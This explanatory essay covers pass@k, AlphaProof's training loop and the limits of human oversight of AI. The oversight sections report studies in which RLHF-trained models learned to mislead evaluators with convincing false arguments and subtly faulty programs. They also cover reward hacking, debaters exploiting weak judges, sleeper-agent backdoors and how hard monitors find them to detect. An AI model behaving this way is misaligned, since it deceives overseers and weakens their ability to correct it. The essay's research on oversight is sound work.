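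By late 2026, the trained model's lead at small k still disappeared at large k after standard training, but this was not a fixed limit of training. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leading models are larger and train for longer.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A fall in pass@256 shows that some solutions have become harder to find, but not that the model has lost them completely, because a model that samples from all possible tokens gives every answer some probability. For the same reason, a model may still be able to solve a problem that it has failed 256 times. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from one in a million to one in a thousand, pass@256 rises from 0.03 to 23 per cent. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

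The value of k that matters depends on how the model will be used. For a user who gets one answer and can't check it, pass@1 matters most. For a next round of training that draws 16 samples per problem, it is pass@16, where Zhang and colleagues' trained model was 8 points ahead of the original. That round would therefore have correct solutions to more problems to train on, even though pass@256 had not improved. Lost variety becomes a problem when a later search makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, as a search for a difficult proof may do.

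Pass@k also assumes that the correct answer can be recognised among the k attempts. This is realistic when a proof checker can verify each one. With essays or research plans, a model may produce one excellent output in 256 attempts without anyone identifying it.

### AlphaProof's supply of new problems

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, combined an exact check with a very large supply of problems. The company published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the loop:

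1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement.
3. Lean checked the results, and each verified proof became training data for the language model.
4. The improved model went on to harder problems.

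*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the training set at 80 million formal problems, about 80 for every problem translated. Even inaccurate translations could be useful. If Gemini changed the meaning of a problem, AlphaProof could still try to prove the new statement, or to disprove it if it was false, and Lean could reliably check the proof in either case.

AlphaProof trained for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People translated the six contest problems by hand, because these translations had to preserve the meaning. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored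 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs until it could solve the original. Easier variations can provide proofs to train on when every attempt at the original fails. The systems solved one problem within minutes but spent up to three days on the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Training on variations of a single problem is closer to search than to amortisation, because it may help little with later problems.

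Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't give results for each round, so it doesn't show whether the gains were slowing. It also doesn't separate the effect of the loop from that of the language model's pre-training. It does show that the loop was still useful after millions of problems, far beyond the point where the self-checking models had stopped improving.

Newer Lean systems have gone further. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the Aristotle system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by Erdős.

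### Fresh problems at the right difficulty

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a model that writes Lean proofs, using only problems that the model solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. Repeating this measurement with each new policy lets a developer drop problems that have become easy and add some that used to be too hard.

Cai and colleagues did something similar over three rounds, with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round, the student first attempted every problem 256 times. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the student had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had failed to solve in 256. The student trained on these solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning on a set chosen to include both hard problems and enough problems it could already solve.

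Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that training can increase coverage, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had found that distillation can do so. The teacher's solutions added outside information, and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't separate their effect from that of choosing harder problems.

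The order of the problems can matter even without a teacher. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a model that checked its own answers reached 44.8 per cent when it trained on easy puzzles before harder ones, and 41.1 per cent when it trained on both together. With the answer key, the figures were 53.3 and 48.8 per cent. Easy puzzles probably give a self-checking model more correct answers to learn from and make its checks more reliable.

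### An outside check, used late

When exact checks are scarce, a developer may do best to save them for the last round. Qi and colleagues' model scored 53.3 per cent when it checked its own answers to the easy puzzles in the first round and used the answer key for the harder ones in the second. Using the key in both rounds gave the same score, while using the key first and self-checking second gave at most 48.0 per cent.

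This result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, but it makes sense because the model's own verdicts are most reliable on easy puzzles, so the key adds less there. After two rounds of self-checking on easy puzzles alone, a third round with the key also raised accuracy, to 52.6 per cent, compared with 44.1 per cent for the best third round of self-checking.

An outside check that makes mistakes can still remove rare correct answers, as Song and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter verifier did. A developer can watch for this by scoring the model against known correct answers on a small set of problems after every round, and checking whether pass@k falls at large k while pass@1 rises.

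### Rewards for variety and older data

A developer can also reward variety directly. Suppose seven of eight correct solutions use algebra and one uses geometry. Ordinary fine-tuning gives algebra seven times as much weight. To make the two methods count equally, the developer can give each a total weight of 1, split equally among its solutions. Each algebraic solution then gets one seventh and the geometric one gets 1. This requires a way to tell methods apart. If it only compares wording, the model may learn to write the same proof in different words.

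Making the output more random has helped little. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until the trained model's outputs were as random as the original's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's. Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

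Keeping data from earlier rounds preserves methods that the current policy no longer uses. Suppose 5 per cent of the solutions in the first round use geometry and none do in the next nine. A policy trained only on the latest round has no examples of geometry. If the developer trains on all ten rounds, each the same size, geometry makes up 0.5 per cent of the data. A policy that copied this mixture would produce at least one geometric solution in 27 per cent of batches of 64, which is enough for a later search to find the method again when a problem needs it.

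Older solutions are more varied but often worse, so a developer who keeps them all also trains the new policy on the clumsy proofs of the early rounds. Keeping only the best few solutions of each kind for each problem avoids much of this, and it gives rare methods more than 0.5 per cent of the data.

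## When people do the checking

AlphaProof could train on millions of problems because Lean checked every proof. No program can check an essay or a research plan in that way, so developers usually train a reward model on people's choices and then use it to train the policy, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Many readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write one. If people can also judge difficult technical work that they couldn't do themselves, they can train systems more capable than they are and keep correcting those systems afterwards. Otherwise, this training would stop improving systems at roughly human ability. Many proposals for overseeing very capable AI depend on people being able to judge work they couldn't do.

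### Leike's case

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) applies the argument to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike's plan only requires people to build a system that is good enough at alignment research, not to solve the whole problem. They would then spend their time judging the system's work instead of doing the research themselves.

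Most of the evidence that checking work is easier than doing it comes from everyday life. Spectators can follow a match between players far more skilled than themselves. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies assess employees in much less time than the employees spend working. Where buyers can't judge quality, as with nutritional supplements, poor products are often widespread.

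Leike also gives figures for peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two committees that considered the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of accurate reviewing than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and because committees that agree can both be wrong.

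Leike accepts that checking is sometimes harder than producing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it can be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it. Outputs designed to deceive are even harder to check. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it.

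Leike proposes recursive reward modelling for work that people can't judge unaided. People first train assistants on tasks they can judge, such as pointing out flaws, and then use the assistants to help judge harder work. Leike expects this to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, takes AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the network learns to predict the choices of its own tree search, as a model for alignment. Christiano would replace tree search with a process that lets a model think for longer, for example by splitting a question into parts. In the version that keeps a person in charge, iterated distillation and amplification works like this:

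1. The developer trains a model to imitate how a person answers questions.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it up, gives the parts to copies of the model and combines their answers. This is amplification.
3. The developer trains a new model to give the combined answer directly. This is distillation.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model as assistants.

Suppose the person always has two assistants, and the first two are useless. The first trained model then imitates one person working alone. The second imitates a person with two such assistants, or three people in all, and the third imitates seven. After $n$ rounds, the model imitates a team of $2^n - 1$ people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

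This assumes perfect imitation and that a team can do the work when each member sees only a small part of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the second assumption always holds. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he gives the example of a huge team of ordinary crowd workers, who probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory even if someone broke the task into small pieces.

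The scheme appeals to Christiano because reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people want, and nobody knows how to write one. Amplification needs only a way to make a policy more capable without changing what it is trying to do. If the first model tries to help the person, and thinking for longer doesn't change that, each round could produce a more capable model that still tries to help.

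### Whether the intentions survive

Tree search itself would not meet this requirement outside games, as Christiano says in the original post. A reader explains in a comment that the search maximises a fixed score, and if that score is slightly wrong, strong optimisation leads away from what people want. Christiano instead proposes amplifying a model by letting it think for longer. This doesn't require a fixed score, but Christiano claims only that it might preserve the model's intentions.

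Another comment points out that every game of Go ends with a winner, which keeps the network's estimates from drifting too far from reality. A person who consults copies of a model about economic policy gets no such correction. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable.

One reader considered distillation the hardest part to make safe. The new model only has to match the amplified system on the training questions, and different rules can produce the same answers. Suppose a personal assistant always asks before spending a client's money, but every purchase in the training data costs less than £100. A model that asks before every purchase would fit the data, but so would one that asks only about purchases under £100.

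In a separate post, Christiano answered that developers could search for inputs that make the model fail and train on them, prove that the model has certain properties, and inspect its internal workings. Christiano thought all three approaches were very difficult but saw no decisive obstacle. The reader replied that a training step restricted in these ways would probably produce weaker systems than an unrestricted one, and guessed that there was only a 5 per cent chance that a safe version would take at most twice as long to develop.

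AlexMennen (2018) argues in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that neither amplification nor distillation has to be perfect. AlphaGo Zero's network copies the search imperfectly, so each training step loses some playing strength, but the next search gains more than training lost. Iterated amplification could work the same way if each round of amplification corrects more errors than distillation introduces.

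A small calculation shows what this requires. Let $e_n$ be the share of a model's decisions that go against the person's intentions after $n$ rounds. If amplification corrects a fraction $c$ of these errors and distillation adds new errors at a rate $d$, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1-c)\,e_n + d,$$

and the error rate approaches $d/c$. If $c$ is one half and $d$ is 1 percentage point, an initial error rate of 10 per cent falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and levels off at 2 per cent.

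The result changes for errors that the person can't recognise, because $c$ is then zero. If distillation adds 0.1 percentage points of these errors in each round, nothing removes them, and after 20 rounds they affect another 2 per cent of decisions. AlexMennen therefore requires that distillation not cause problems that the next amplification leaves uncorrected.

### Judging a flaw and explaining it

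Whether people notice a problem may depend on whether an assistant can explain it to them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to write short summaries on a given topic, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to describe the flaws in words. They measured all three abilities by the quality of the summaries that resulted:

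- For generating, they took the average quality of a single summary.
- For judging, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it scored higher.
- For explaining, the model criticised both summaries, and people's ratings of how serious the criticisms were decided which to keep.

Judging and explaining both gave better results than generating alone, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. Explaining worked better than judging on addition and reading comprehension but worse on summaries, where larger models did not close the gap. The models may therefore have detected flaws in the summaries that they didn't put into words. But their judgments could also have relied on clues such as writing style, which can help predict whether a summary is poor without identifying any flaw in it.

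A person who relies on a model's explanations may approve a wrong output if the model can't explain why it is wrong. Leike proposes rejecting any output that the AI assistants can't support with evidence. As with any strict verifier, people would then also reject good work that nobody can justify to them.

Even incomplete explanations helped people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, then asked other people to look for problems. The second group found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time without help and 45 per cent of the time with eight criticisms from a model, each with a margin of about 5 points. The share of their own criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 73 per cent without help and 71 per cent with it.

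The reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, on a task that people can do in about ten minutes. The models had learned from human examples, without reinforcement learning, so they had not been trained to get their answers past a reviewer.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training does reward this. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

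For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote about two simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False-accept rate before training (%) | False-accept rate after training (%) |
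|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. People's overall error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

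The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. Their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' own tests, whereas the original model's faulty programs usually failed the first one. Models trained instead on correctness misled people far less.

Training can raise the false-accept rate, the share of a model's errors that people miss, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and people notice the 80 obvious ones but miss the 20 subtle ones. The false-accept rate is 20 per cent. If training removes 70 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, people miss 20 of the remaining 30, and the rate rises to 67 per cent. The model has improved, although its remaining errors are harder to catch. Wen and colleagues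 found a worse case, in which accuracy did not improve and the models replaced obvious errors with subtle ones.

The effect on the training loop can be large. If half of the programs are correct and people accept 80 per cent of those, a rise in the false-accept rate from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent lowers the correct share of accepted programs from 73 to 63 per cent.

The models were small and are now old, and more time might have helped the evaluators. But the problem does not depend on weak models, because a more capable model may make fewer errors but be better at making the remaining ones look right.

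### Help that makes people agree with the model

Newer experiments suggest that AI help can improve people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted.

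Without help, the groups were right on 62.5 per cent of questions, and the model Claude Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of all the questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0 per cent.

Sonnet then gave people three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The groups' overall accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7 per cent. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, so people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When Google's Gemini split the questions into smaller parts and filled in many of the answers, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

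These comparisons were observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the change. The help was also poor in places. In one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller parts, leaving people little to do but agree. Still, both methods had the same effect, and neither was designed to mislead anyone.

When a person's job in the training loop is to catch a model's errors, overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because it also counts agreement with the model's correct answers, which adds nothing. Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between the human and AI answers automatically, for example by comparing how confident the person and the model were. On average, this did no better than using whichever source was more accurate.

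Two earlier papers describe related difficulties. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review which found that people find it harder to add value when the AI alone is better than they are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged answers from a system they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that giving such people useful help is far from simple.

### Debate

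Debate is meant to avoid this problem by having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, who decides which is right. If one model makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it, whereas a single adviser arguing for a wrong answer has no opponent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, who argued for the right statement in some cases and the wrong one in others, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

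The improvement is statistically significant, but part of it may come from the low starting point, since the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. With roughly a hundred people in each of the five experiments, a final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two statements. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

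Debate was less reliable when weaker models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. That fall may be due to chance. Judges' reliability matters because human judgement is expensive and developers would like models to judge most debates.

Carro and colleagues review earlier results suggesting that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text that only they can read. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. In newer work, training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model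 earns a reward without doing the task properly.

### Research whose results are hard to judge

Alignment research is hard to check because its most important conclusions may be impossible to test safely. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In some research, people only have to check whether a number has improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but new experiments can show that they were wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can do little except think and argue, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

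Carlsmith thinks much alignment research belongs to the first two kinds. AI systems already do some of it well. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Benchmarks could measure this progress, so the result is only weak evidence of how well AI systems do research that benchmarks can't measure.

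Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to improve the checking of conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which kinds of help let people find them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a system as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

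Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more sceptical. They argue that even experimental alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. Training on people's approval then leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some errors may also be unlike any a human researcher would make. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

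They also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies find a new system safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance that they all miss the problem is at least 5 per cent. Agents with the same parameters and training data are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

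In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a mistake might become apparent only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that people are poor at evaluating conceptual research and that assessing a system's safety is partly conceptual. They disagree mainly about how much of this work has to be right before AI systems can help with the rest. Carlsmith expects people to manage that part largely by themselves. Bowkis and colleagues object that every new generation of research agents needs its own safety assessment, so the hardest kind of judgement is needed at the start and in every later round.

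The experiments with human judges can't settle this, because researchers need questions with known answers to measure accuracy. But they give the sceptics some support, since people had trouble catching a model's errors even on questions much easier than whether an advanced system is safe.

Leike's reply to any pessimist is that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, then research by people has the same problem, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else. Carlsmith points out, however, that people who read a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may not have the same evidence about an AI system.

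### Checking the output and checking the system

A detailed, consistent alibi convinces a detective partly because few people could invent one. Carlsmith uses this example to distinguish evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. If the suspect were far more intelligent than the detective, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

For some purposes, people only need to check the output. If Lean accepts a proof of the right theorem, it doesn't matter what kind of system wrote it. During search, a verifier checks each output before anyone relies on it. But the policy trained on the search results answers new prompts directly, often with no check, so people need to know how it will behave on prompts that nobody tested.

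Checked outputs can't fully answer this. Let $D$ be the set of prompts on which people have checked a policy. If two policies satisfy

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \pi_2(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D,$$

then any check that sees only their outputs on $D$ treats them the same, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. The two purchasing assistants are an example. Selection can favour policies that ask before spending £50, but it can't distinguish a policy that also asks before spending £5,000 from one that doesn't.

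More checks help only if they include the prompts on which the policies differ. Suppose a policy behaves badly on one prompt in 100,000. Ten thousand random checks will miss this about 90 per cent of the time, but if the policy answers a million prompts a day, it will behave badly on about ten of them. If it misbehaves only in situations that never arise before release, no number of random checks beforehand will find the problem.

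Researchers have deliberately built similar models. One, called a sleeper agent, wrote flawed programs only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected these programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model that had learned to mislead people, it did little better than guessing. This may be because their model did not represent its programs as wrong.

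People can also test how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. For example, if they can judge physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train a model on the first level and measure how it does on the second. Carlsmith regards the result as evidence about the third level, unless the model deliberately behaves well whenever people can check it.

Leike would rather not rely on such predictions. In Leike's plan, people keep checking a sample of the system's work after its release, watch for unfamiliar situations, and retrain the system when its behaviour changes. This is a form of DAgger, with people as the expert, and it can correct properties that the original selection never tested. It works only if people recognise the bad behaviour and the first few failures do no irreversible harm.
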